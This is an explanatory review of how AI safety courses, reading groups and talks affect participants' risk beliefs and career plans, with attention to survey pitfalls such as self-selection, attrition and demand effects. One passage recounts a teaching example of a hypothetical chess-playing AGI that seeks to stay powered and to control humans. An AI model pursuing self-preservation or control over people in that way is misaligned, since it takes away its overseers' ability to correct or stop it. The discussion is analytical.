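# What AI safety courses and introductory fellowships change in students' risk beliefs and career plans

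## The programmes, the outcomes they report and the problem of selection

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Since about 2021, people have set up a number of short programmes to introduce newcomers to the field: university classes, free online courses, and weekly reading groups that students run for one another. Their organisers mostly want participants to understand the arguments for worrying about AI, and hope that some will go on to work on the problem. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses, focused its founding announcement on career change, arguing that many capable people wanted more support before taking the "career-switching leap".

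Funders now spend heavily on AI safety programmes. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million, according to its *About us* page, and Kairos (2026), a non-profit that supports student groups and research training, announced $50 million over two years from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Many programmes report that participants leave more worried about AI or later work in AI safety. It is harder to establish whether the programme caused the change, because the people who choose a programme, finish it and answer its surveys are an unusual group before it starts.

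### The programmes

Some programmes are for-credit university courses, such as the University of Chicago's *Are We Doomed?* The writer Rivka Galchen described a session in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton lectured several dozen students by Zoom on whether AI poses an existential threat. They had prepared by reading about topics including how AI could make it easier to engineer biological weapons. Some students presumably take such a course for the credit or because it fits their timetable, which would make the class slightly less self-selected than participants in the other programmes.

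In an online cohort course, small groups work through the same material on the same schedule and discuss it with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact offers free courses of 25 to 40 hours. People apply for a place and take the course either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

Student groups run introductory fellowships, which are part-time reading and discussion programmes for newcomers that usually last 6 to 12 weeks. Despite the name, they are normally unpaid and involve no research post. At Harvard, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs an eight-week version, the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, in which each group meets for two hours a week over lunch or dinner. Its parallel policy fellowship requires no work outside the meetings. People who want to go further often then apply to a research fellowship such as MATS, where they do a supervised project (the autumn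 2026 cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London).

The shared reading-group curriculum began in Cambridge, England. The only regular AI safety activity there in 2020 was a group that discussed a paper or blog post. Its members had very different backgrounds, and keen newcomers tended to stop coming because they lacked context. In November of that year the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of AI safety groups tried it out between January and March 2021, in two cohorts of five, partly so that they could lead later rounds. The next round, that summer, was online and had 168 participants from around the world and 28 facilitators. It consisted of seven weekly discussions of an hour and a half, with about two hours of reading a week. The main organiser was EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism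 movement, which encourages people to choose careers and donations by how much good they do. EA Cambridge made the curriculum public and offered how-to guides to anyone who wanted to run a local version. In 2022 the same team founded BlueDot.

The programmes have grown quickly since then. BlueDot Impact counts 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in all by 2026, though its totals include courses on biosecurity. Kairos supported 65 organisers of student groups at 51 universities in autumn 2025 and says it now supports over 100 a semester. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative alone admitted about 170 people to its fellowships in the 2025–26 academic year.

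### Beliefs, plans and moves

Programmes report three kinds of outcome: what participants believe, what they say they will do, and what they later do.

Surveys ask most directly about a person's risk estimate, the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (informally, "p(doom)"). Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked respondents what probability they "put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents were to assume that AI companies carry on largely without outside interference, and they chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%. The assumption matters when comparing surveys, because someone who expects governments to step in could give a much lower answer to the same question without it.

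Other surveys measure attitudes, often by using a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Survey writers ask respondents to rate their agreement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", because they can compare the answers with existing benchmarks. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% agreed, and *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found agreement of around 40% among 273 students.

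However, agreement with the statement is a loose measure of worry. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can agree wholeheartedly, given the stakes, while another person who puts it at 20% can disagree because they object to the comparison with nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up survey, asked respondents to explain their answers and warns that people may be reacting to the specifics of the statement rather than to the idea of AI risk in general.

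Programmes usually record participants' stated career plans as a likelihood. At the end of the summer 2021 Cambridge round, the organisers asked participants how likely they now were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. The average rise was 10%. The organisers had good reason to ask both questions at the end, because applicants have an incentive to sound committed and their answers on the application form would be too high. But participants who enjoyed the course can easily remember having been less interested than they were, which would inflate the rise.

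Actual moves are the jobs, degrees and projects that people later take up. Organisers trace them through alumni follow-ups, which are surveys or searches of public records such as LinkedIn, done months or years later. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", a figure that depends heavily on which roles count as impactful. Kairos had an AI agent look for past participants in full-time AI safety jobs, checked each result by hand, and found around 80. This method doesn't rely on alumni to reply, but calculating a rate would also require the number of people searched for.

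Participants can change on one of these outcomes and not on the others. One participant in the 2021 round finished more certain that AI safety was the wrong career for them, but still wanted to follow the field. People's actions can also differ widely from their plans. When Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative sorted fellowship graduates into research teams, the organisers expected only two of the six projects to produce something publishable. They attributed this partly to students having given up nothing by agreeing to join at the start.

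### What a programme's effect is

For each outcome, the effect of a programme on its participants is their average outcome with the programme minus the average outcome the same people would have had, at the same date, without it:

$$\text{effect} = Y_1 - Y_0$$

An organiser can measure $Y_1$, but nobody observes the counterfactual, $Y_0$, because the participants took the programme. Every evaluation method is a way of finding a substitute for $Y_0$.

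A before-and-after survey, which puts the same questions to participants at the start and at the end, uses their starting value $Y_B$ as the stand-in. The change it records splits into two parts:

$$Y_1 - Y_B = (Y_1 - Y_0) + (Y_0 - Y_B)$$

The first bracket is the fellowship's effect, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. Suppose a group's average risk estimate rises from 20% to 30% over a semester, but the same students would have reached 27% without the fellowship, by reading the news and talking to friends. The survey records a rise of 10 points, of which the fellowship caused 3. A survey can also understate the effect. If the students' average estimate would have fallen to 15% without the fellowship, the true effect would be 15 points.

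How well participants' starting point shows what would have happened without a programme depends on the outcome and on the time between the two surveys. Almost nothing else happens to an audience during a two-hour lecture, so their views beforehand are a decent estimate of what their views would have been without it. Over two or three years, the starting point is a poor estimate, especially for jobs. Hardly any undergraduates work in AI safety when they join a reading group, because hardly any work full-time at all, and some would have entered the field after graduating even without the group. The same caution applies to the most striking number in this area, a rise from 5% to 37% in the share of one BlueDot cohort working in AI safety.

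The other common stand-in for $Y_0$ is a comparison group of people who did not take the programme. If their average outcome is $C$, then

$$Y_1 - C = (Y_1 - Y_0) + (Y_0 - C)$$

and the second bracket is now the selection effect, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if the programme had never run.

### How the figures go wrong

Self-selection is the most obvious source of such a difference. On a hypothetical campus of 1,000 students, 40 already intend to work in AI safety. All 40 join the fellowship, along with 60 who are only curious. Three years later, 30 of the original 40 work in the field and nobody else does. The organisers can truthfully report that 30% of participants went into AI safety, compared with none of the other 900 students, even though the fellowship changed no one's career. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative observed something similar among its members.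 Almost all those who completed competitive fellowships, or who seem likely to stay in the field, had expressed an interest early on. The Cambridge organisers advertised the 2021 round through AI safety and effective altruism mailing lists, whose readers had mostly encountered the arguments already.

The same problem affects comparisons of attitudes. Hirabayashi and colleagues found that the 98 students in their sample who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the extinction statement than the 175 who had not (p = 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation). The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have been the ones who signed up. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, its results can't show which explanation is right.

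Organisers add a second filter when they choose whom to admit. Suppose 200 people apply and the organisers take the 50 with the strongest records. A year later, 20 of the 50 (40%) have AI safety jobs, compared with 15 of the 150 they turned away (10%). If employers look for roughly the same qualities as the organisers did, that gap would appear even if the fellowship had no effect. Programmes vary widely in how selective they are. AISST accepts about half of its hundred-odd applicants, whereas Georgia Tech's policy fellowship took roughly 22 of 94 in autumn 2025 and 21 of 27 the following spring. The Georgia Tech organisers call their selection noisy and think they missed several great applicants in the autumn. That noise is useful to an evaluator because it means that applicants just below the cutoff closely resemble those just above it, and a regression discontinuity design estimates a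 programme's effect by comparing these two groups.

Attrition, the loss of participants during a course, can change a cohort's average risk estimate even if nobody changes their mind. In a cohort of 20, ten sceptics might put the risk at 10% and ten worriers at 30%, for an average of 20%. If eight of the sceptics get bored and stop coming, the final survey reaches two sceptics and ten worriers, and the average rises to nearly 27%. An organiser can remove this effect by using only matched respondents, meaning people whose "before" and "after" answers can be linked. The twelve who stayed then show no change. But this result holds only for finishers, because matching can't show how the eight leavers would have answered at the end. Leavers are often a large group. At Georgia Tech, technical cohorts finished at about half their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%.

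Some of those who finish do not fill in the form, and alumni are harder still to reach. Suppose 100 people complete a course and 20 of them now work in AI safety. A follow-up survey goes out. The 20 are proud of their jobs and 18 reply; of the other 80, only 22 do. Among the 40 replies, 45% report working in the field, more than double the true share. Non-response bias of this kind is difficult to correct, because the people who could show its size are the ones who stayed silent. It is possible, however, to say how bad it could be. If a share $r$ of participants respond and a share $s$ of those say yes, then confirmed yeses make up $rs$ of the whole group. The silent share, $1 - r$, might contain no yeses or nothing but yeses. So

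$$rs \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; rs + (1 - r)$$

In the invented survey, $r$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.45, so the true share is somewhere between 18% and 78%. The bounds are always $1 - r$ apart, whatever the respondents said, so the only way to narrow them without assumptions is to get answers from more of the missing people.

In the 2021 Cambridge round, 83 of the 168 participants filled in the final form. Of those, 42% said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 49% reported no change and 5% were less concerned. With a response rate $r$ of 0.49, the share of all participants who became more concerned could be anywhere from 21% to 71%. The extremes are unlikely, because they require that either none or all of the non-respondents became more concerned, but the responses don't show whether most participants did. Setting every non-respondent's estimate first to 0% and then to 100% gives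 the equivalent range for an average risk estimate.

Even when every student responds, some may not answer frankly. Suppose 30 students privately put the risk at 10% both before and after an eight-week programme led by a visibly worried facilitator they like. If ten of them write 25% on the last evening because it seems the polite or intelligent answer, the group's average rises to 15%. Researchers call this a demand effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it may have affected their own survey of people who had just heard a talk arguing that AI threatens human survival, and they note that anonymous polling reduces the pressure without removing it. Students have more reason to give the answer they think is expected when they respond under their own names to a lecturer who will grade them. Demand effects can also make a programme look less effective than it is, as when applicants exaggerate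 their commitment to get in and so leave little room for later answers to show an increase.

Finally, events outside the classroom can change students' risk estimates during a course. Suppose the average estimate is 15% when a course starts in February, an AI system causes a serious and widely reported accident in April, and the average is 25% by May. Suppose also that the students' flatmates, who took no course, went from 15% to 25% over the same months. This problem matters in 2026 because the American public is already worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

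A single poll can't show a trend, but other polling suggests that the trend in worry about AI differs between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% and 44%). Worry among participants in a mostly liberal programme could therefore rise by almost 20 points over three years even if the programme taught them nothing. Events also affect who applies. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants traced their interest to recent news, such as reports about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Organisers can subtract much of this drift by surveying similar non-participants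 on the same two dates, since the news reaches both groups.

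## Belief change after a few hours of argument: a philosophy class and a public lecture

Surveying people before and after a short class or a single lecture is the simplest way to see whether hearing the case for AI risk changes their beliefs, because little else happens between the two surveys. But a change measured the same evening may fade within a week.

### Three sessions with two philosophy classes

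In the spring of 2011, Geoff Anders taught two undergraduate philosophy classes about the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. He spent three sessions on it with each class and surveyed the students before and after. In *AGI threat persuasion study*, Anders (2011) writes that his goal was to move them "as far as possible" towards believing that an AGI would soon cause human extinction. An earlier version of his abstract put the goal more bluntly, as convincing them that "all of us are going to be killed by an artificial intelligence".

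Anders had the students come up with the ideas themselves. He asked them to imagine an AGI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player, and to work out what it would do. They suggested studying the rules and calculating moves. Anders pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power, and a machine that is off can't get better at chess. A backup generator would fix that, but the humans might not want to install one. He told the students that they had solved the power problem and replaced it with a "human compliance problem". In a few steps the class had gone from chess to a machine with a reason to control people. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

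Anders also picked material because it was unsettling. He showed a video of BigDog, a robot that many people find creepy, and two clips from *Terminator 2*, one showing a future war between humans and robots and the other with the most ominous dialogue he could find. His abstract describes the methods as "rational and non-rational".

After the three sessions, students expected AGI's impact to be larger and worse than they had at first. The shift was statistically significant, but that doesn't show how large it was. Even a large shift on these scales could fall well short of Anders's goal, because a student can come to expect much more harm from AGI without expecting it to kill everyone.

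*Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a discussion thread about the study, records how a reader found a mistake in the table of scores. Three students in the 8:30 a.m. class had no "before" score because they had answered only the second survey. The table in effect counted their missing answers as zero, so each student's "change" score equaled their "after" score. This affected the averages for that class and for the two classes combined, but not the final conclusions, because Anders drew those from a separate table that left out anyone with only one survey. He corrected the mistake, but it returned in version 1.3 of the paper, apparently because he had edited an older file, and he had to fix it again.

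Another reader couldn't think of any threat already in some undergraduates' minds that "a competent believing professor requiring attendance couldn't, on average, increase". This reader wanted control groups, and suggestions in the thread included classes taught about an alien invasion or the biblical End Times. Others objected that Anders had invited no expert who disagreed with him and had given students no time outside class to look for counterarguments.

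Anders replied that the "before" surveys already showed what students would think without any teaching about AGI, and that he was testing a method of persuasion, not how students would respond to an unbiased presentation of the evidence. The first point is reasonable, since a student's opinion of AGI probably wouldn't change much on its own over three sessions. The second is fair too, but it limits what the result can show. If a class on alien invasion had shifted students' views just as much, Anders could have called his method a success, but nobody could have credited the shift in the AGI class to the arguments about AI.

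A later poll included something close to the missing control group. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey of the American public in which people gave a risk estimate, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave an estimate again. Ten of the arguments said that AI might threaten humanity, and the other was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The dummy ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, but third from the top in how compelling people found it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Across the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", but the dummy's results suggest that part of the change between two answers given a few minutes apart is noise.

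The students' change in belief also doesn't show that the argument was sound. Anders relied on the premise that an AGI with almost any goals would cause a catastrophe for humans if it pursued them in a way that had an enormous impact on the world. Commenters replied that almost any string of characters is gibberish, yet most books are readable because authors don't choose characters at random, and engineers won't choose an AGI's goals at random either. To reach the conclusion, Anders also needed the premise that giving an AGI safe goals is very difficult and that a first attempt will probably fail. Many AI safety researchers would defend that premise, and one commenter did, on the grounds that an AGI able to take over the world leaves no time for debugging.

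### An hour at Harvard

The better-documented case is a public event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and audience members asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether large language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better.

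Kestin and Soares wrote up the surveys together. One was the speaker and the other the moderator, so the speaker helped assess his own persuasiveness. Their counts are detailed enough for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic, but their interpretations deserve more caution.

Harvard (2026) advertised the talk under the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", with a blurb about a race that "has put us on the path to extinction", so the audience knew what to expect. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered the survey before the talk and 113 after it. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys. Another 40 answered only the first and 24 only the second.

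Only 13 of the 89 participants were students: nine graduate students or postdocs and four undergraduates. Another 45 worked outside academia and 13 had retired. The study is therefore mostly about non-students who go to book talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kestin and Soares found no significant differences between the 25 people with a university affiliation and the other 64, but with groups that small, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

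The main question was how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment would be if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The seven answer bands were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares converted each band to its midpoint, so 40–60% counts as 50% and 60–80% as 70%.

The median answer was already 50%, and the mean 50.5%, before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the 1,321 people who answered the original version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Much of the gap probably comes from self-selection, and some from two and a half years of AI progress. The wording also matters, because the researchers' version had no clause about unimpeded companies.

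The answer bands may also have pushed estimates up. AI Impacts found that people gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider, possibly because buttons such as "<1%" and "1–5%" made very low answers look acceptable. At Harvard, the lowest band was "under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and five of the seven bands began at 20% or higher. Someone who thought the risk was 3% might have hesitated to choose a label that included "impossible".

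Other groups also give high estimates. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that engineering students put the probability of catastrophic consequences from AI at 46.7% on average. Their answers clustered around two peaks, near 21% and 61%, so the average describes few of them. A teacher who starts with a class like that could raise the estimates of half the students and lower those of the rest.

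In the Harvard audience, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, so there was almost no room for an increase. Agreement rose to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. By comparison, about 40% of the undergraduates whom Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed two years earlier agreed with the statement.

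### Why the median rose by 20 points and most people didn't move

Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) chose the same risk band after the event as before, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

These figures are consistent because the median is the answer of the person in the middle, the 45th of 89. Suppose that 46 people started below 60% and 43 above it. The 45th answer is then in the 40–60% band, so the median is 50%. If two people near the middle move above 60%, there are 44 people below it and 45 above. The 45th answer is now in the 60–80% band, so the median rises to 70% even though 87 people haven't changed their answers. The actual numbers on either side of 60% may have been different, but with bands this wide the median either stays the same or moves by at least a whole band. The mean is a better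 summary here because it includes everyone's change, counting those who didn't move as zero.

Some of those who moved must have gone a long way. Neighbouring midpoints are never more than 20 points apart. If all 29 risers had gone up one band, and the six others had come down by the smallest possible step of 10 points, the average rise would have been at most 5.8 points:

$$\frac{29 \times 20 - 6 \times 10}{89} \approx 5.8$$

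The actual figure was about 6.4, so at least one person rose by two bands or more. The bands also misstate the size of some changes. A move from 42% to 58% counts as no change, while a move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point rise.

The 91 unmatched attendees add a wider uncertainty. The 29 who rose are 33% of the matched group but 16% of the 180 who attended, which would be the share if none of the 91 had risen. If all 91 had risen, the share would be 67%. Neither extreme is likely, but some of the 40 people who filled in only the first survey may have left early because they were unimpressed.

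### Newcomers moved most

The final survey asked people how much they had heard or read, before that day, about arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. People who had heard less tended to change their beliefs more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 16 (52%) | 3 (10%) | +10 |
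| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 24 (75%) | 1 (3%) | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 (80%) | 2 (20%) | −4 |
| All matched | 89 | 29 (33%) | 54 (61%) | 6 (7%) | +6 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing at all and who, by subtraction, went up. The rank correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.)

The most natural explanation is that people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account, so they learned little from an hour with Soares. Newcomers may also have been more willing to agree with a confident speaker, especially if they couldn't think of objections themselves. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about language models, but two people who each lowered their answer are weak evidence for this.

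A further problem is that people rated their earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone whose mind had just changed might well decide that they hadn't known much before, and someone whose mind hadn't changed might feel like an expert. Either tendency would produce some of the gradient even if real knowledge made no difference. Asking the familiarity question in the first survey would have avoided this.

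A much larger experiment gives the pattern weaker support. Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports a test on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He used the last digit of their birth dates to assign them one of four essays on AI risk, or a placebo essay about whether we live in a simulation, and then asked them to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Concern rose by half a point overall and by 0.8 among the roughly 1,000 people who had only "a little familiarity" with the subject, which Alexander judged not much different from the rest. The direction matches the Harvard result, but the gap between newcomers and others is far smaller. His newcomers were also regular readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk, so they may have been less new to it than the 15 at Harvard.

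### What 3,734 to 1 means

To express the strength of their evidence, Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that a person who changes their answer is equally likely to go up or down, as with a coin toss. The alternative is that the chance of going up equals the proportion who actually did, 29 out of 35. The 54 who didn't change drop out of the calculation. The ratio is

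$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}734$$

so the data are 3,734 times as probable under the alternative as under the null.

The ratio overstates the evidence because Kestin and Soares set the alternative after seeing the data. They put the chance of going up at 29/35, the value that best fits 29 rises and 6 falls, and nobody could have named that value in advance. A ratio calculated this way can never favour the null hypothesis, since the best-fitting value always does at least as well as one half. It can also look impressive with very little data. Two experts changed their answers and both went down, which gives 4 to 1 in favour of a downward trend, but two fair coin tosses would produce a 4 to 1 ratio half the time.

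A stricter comparison would commit to an alternative before the event. Someone with no idea what to expect could treat every chance of going up, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible, and average the probability of the data over all of them. The ratio then falls to

$$2^{35}\int_0^1 p^{29}(1-p)^6\,dp = \frac{2^{35}}{36\binom{35}{6}} \approx 588$$

This is about a sixth of the published figure but still strong evidence that upward moves were more common than downward ones. Thirty-five people could lean upwards because Soares had good arguments, because he was good company, or because a higher answer seemed appropriate after a talk with that title. Any of these would lead us to expect a split of about 29 to 6, so the ratio can't distinguish between them. The calculation also treats the 35 as independent, although they sat in the same hall and heard the same jokes and applause. Surveying a second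 audience on another night would therefore be more informative than surveying another 89 people from the first.

### Whether greater confidence shows a real change of mind

The surveys also asked people how confident they were in their estimates, on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"). The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their risk estimates also tended to gain confidence (rank correlation 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that participants had genuinely updated their beliefs, because they left with more clarity about the question rather than more doubt.

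This seems like a weak inference. A persuasive speaker makes people surer of themselves whether or not he is right. Someone who raised their answer to suit the mood of the room, the demand effect that Kestin and Soares concede, could easily have reported higher confidence too. The newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 of a point, after about an hour on a question that divides people who have studied it for years. Only seven people in the whole matched group became less sure, although one might have expected several of the newcomers to do so on finding the problem harder than they had thought.

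The set-up may have mattered as much as the arguments. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer them, and no opponent was there to press them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards the sceptics after they argued their side in a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the swing may partly reflect who replied. In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument for AI risk, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. A reading group whose facilitator answers every objection would probably resemble the Harvard event more than the debate.

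### A short reading for AI experts

People who work on AI might be harder to persuade than a book-talk audience. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, after emailing about 1,090. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements before and after they read a passage that took less than five minutes. The statements included "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Because respondents gave levels of agreement rather than probabilities, the results can't go on the same scale as the Harvard ones.

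The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why AI might not do what its designers want; Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Unlike Anders and the Harvard study, Field therefore had a comparison group that went through the same procedure without reading the argument.

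He found a slight shift towards concern, too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *WIRED* piece. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some were scornful. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that nobody should predict the future by extending a graph.

Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool that people can control or an agent that they can't, and that they may be defensive about them. That could be right, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 on the five-point scale. With groups of 22, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

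$$1.19 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{22}} \approx 0.36$$

and a study needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or one full point, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing each person's change with their own starting answer would be more sensitive, though probably not enough to pick up a shift of a tenth or a fifth of a point. Five minutes of reading would do well to achieve more than that.

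The survey also suggests that newcomers may not be easy to persuade. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, so much of the argument was presumably new to them, yet their views barely changed. Field nevertheless concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. He notes that those who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the field's terms, and his sample included AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where he ran the survey. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the readings might have had more effect, unless they were too short.

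### Whether the change lasts

Anders, Kestin and Soares, and Field all stopped measuring once the teaching, the talk or the reading was over, so we can't tell from their studies whether any change of mind lasted. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for an introductory fellowship that hopes to influence people's careers.

The Harvard data hint that hearing the case for AI risk doesn't raise people's estimates for good. If it did, those who had heard a great deal about it should have arrived with higher estimates than those who had heard only a little, but Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and estimates before the event. Afterwards, greater familiarity was linked to lower estimates, and newcomers ended up above the people who knew the subject well. Perhaps the effect of a first encounter wears off, or later reading supplies the counterarguments. It's also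 possible that sceptics who know the subject like to attend such talks in order to disagree, in which case the pattern isn't evidence about persistence.

A month after his readers had finished the essays, Alexander asked them to rate their concern again. It had initially risen by 0.5 points and had since fallen by about 0.2, and he estimates that around two-thirds of the effect remained. All four groups that had read about AI risk were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. News about AI that month can't explain the difference, because the placebo group could have seen it too.

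Only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second, so the follow-up could exaggerate how much of the change lasted if readers who had lost interest in AI risk were the ones who didn't return. Some readers may also have been polite to a writer they liked, both in the first survey and a month later. Alexander had left out the first set of questions for about half the sample, so that those people had no earlier answer to raise, but commenters pointed out that anyone who had read an essay on AI risk could tell what it was meant to do.

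These studies also measured only opinions. Nobody asked the Harvard audience or Anders's students whether they intended to study AI safety, apply for a course or change jobs. People who become more aware of the risk don't always change even their other opinions on AI. *Paper Summary*, an account of surveys in which Americans and Dutch people saw media items about existential risk from AI, reports that awareness increased but support for military involvement in AI development did not.

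## ML Safety Scholars 2022: a paid summer course with a complete survey of its graduates

Machine Learning Safety Scholars was an online course that the Center for AI Safety ran once, in the summer of 2022. Its students worked for ten weeks, compared with the hour that Soares's Harvard audience spent listening. The organisers asked students about their careers as well as their opinions. Every graduate completed the final survey, while the Cambridge organisers heard from only half of their 2021 participants.

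### Ten weeks of paid study

TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022), organisers writing under their forum names, announced the course in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* less than seven weeks before it began. They wanted to teach undergraduates enough machine learning to do empirical safety research (experiments on existing AI systems) later. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the course. More than 450 people applied, and the Center admitted just over 100.

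Students spent two weeks on an MIT course in machine learning and three on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. They then spent three weeks on safety, with recorded lectures by Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, and could then do a final project. Students had to pass programming and written assignments, summarise research papers and join a discussion each week. Anyone could study the same lectures alone for free, but the programme added deadlines, teaching assistants and pay. Those who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project.

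Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, reports that 78% of graduates spent more than 20 hours a week on it and 47% spent more than 30. At that rate, a scholar did about as much work in one week as a member of the 2021 Cambridge reading groups did in seven.

The course introduced the case for worrying about AI gradually. According to the curriculum in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, students began with a popular documentary in which the experts contradict one another, and had to investigate one of its claims. In week four they read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. In week five they read a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. From week six, all the discussion readings were by Woodside and Hendrycks.

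Few of the graduates were new to the subject, which is unsurprising because the Center had advertised mainly through effective altruism groups and online forums. Woodside found that 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals (the course built on the Cambridge curriculum) or a similar reading group. We can therefore learn little from the survey about how people respond when they first encounter the arguments.

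### What the graduates said

At the end of the course, graduates filled in an anonymous survey, then confirmed on a separate form, under their own names, that they had done so. The Center required this confirmation before it paid the stipend, and all 63 graduates took part. This method removes non-response bias among graduates. It should also weaken the demand effect, because students could criticize the course anonymously and still get paid. An unpaid reading group would struggle to copy the method because it has no stipend to withhold.

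Of the 63 graduates, 44 (70%) said the course made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it made the problem seem less important. The other 18 presumably noticed no difference.

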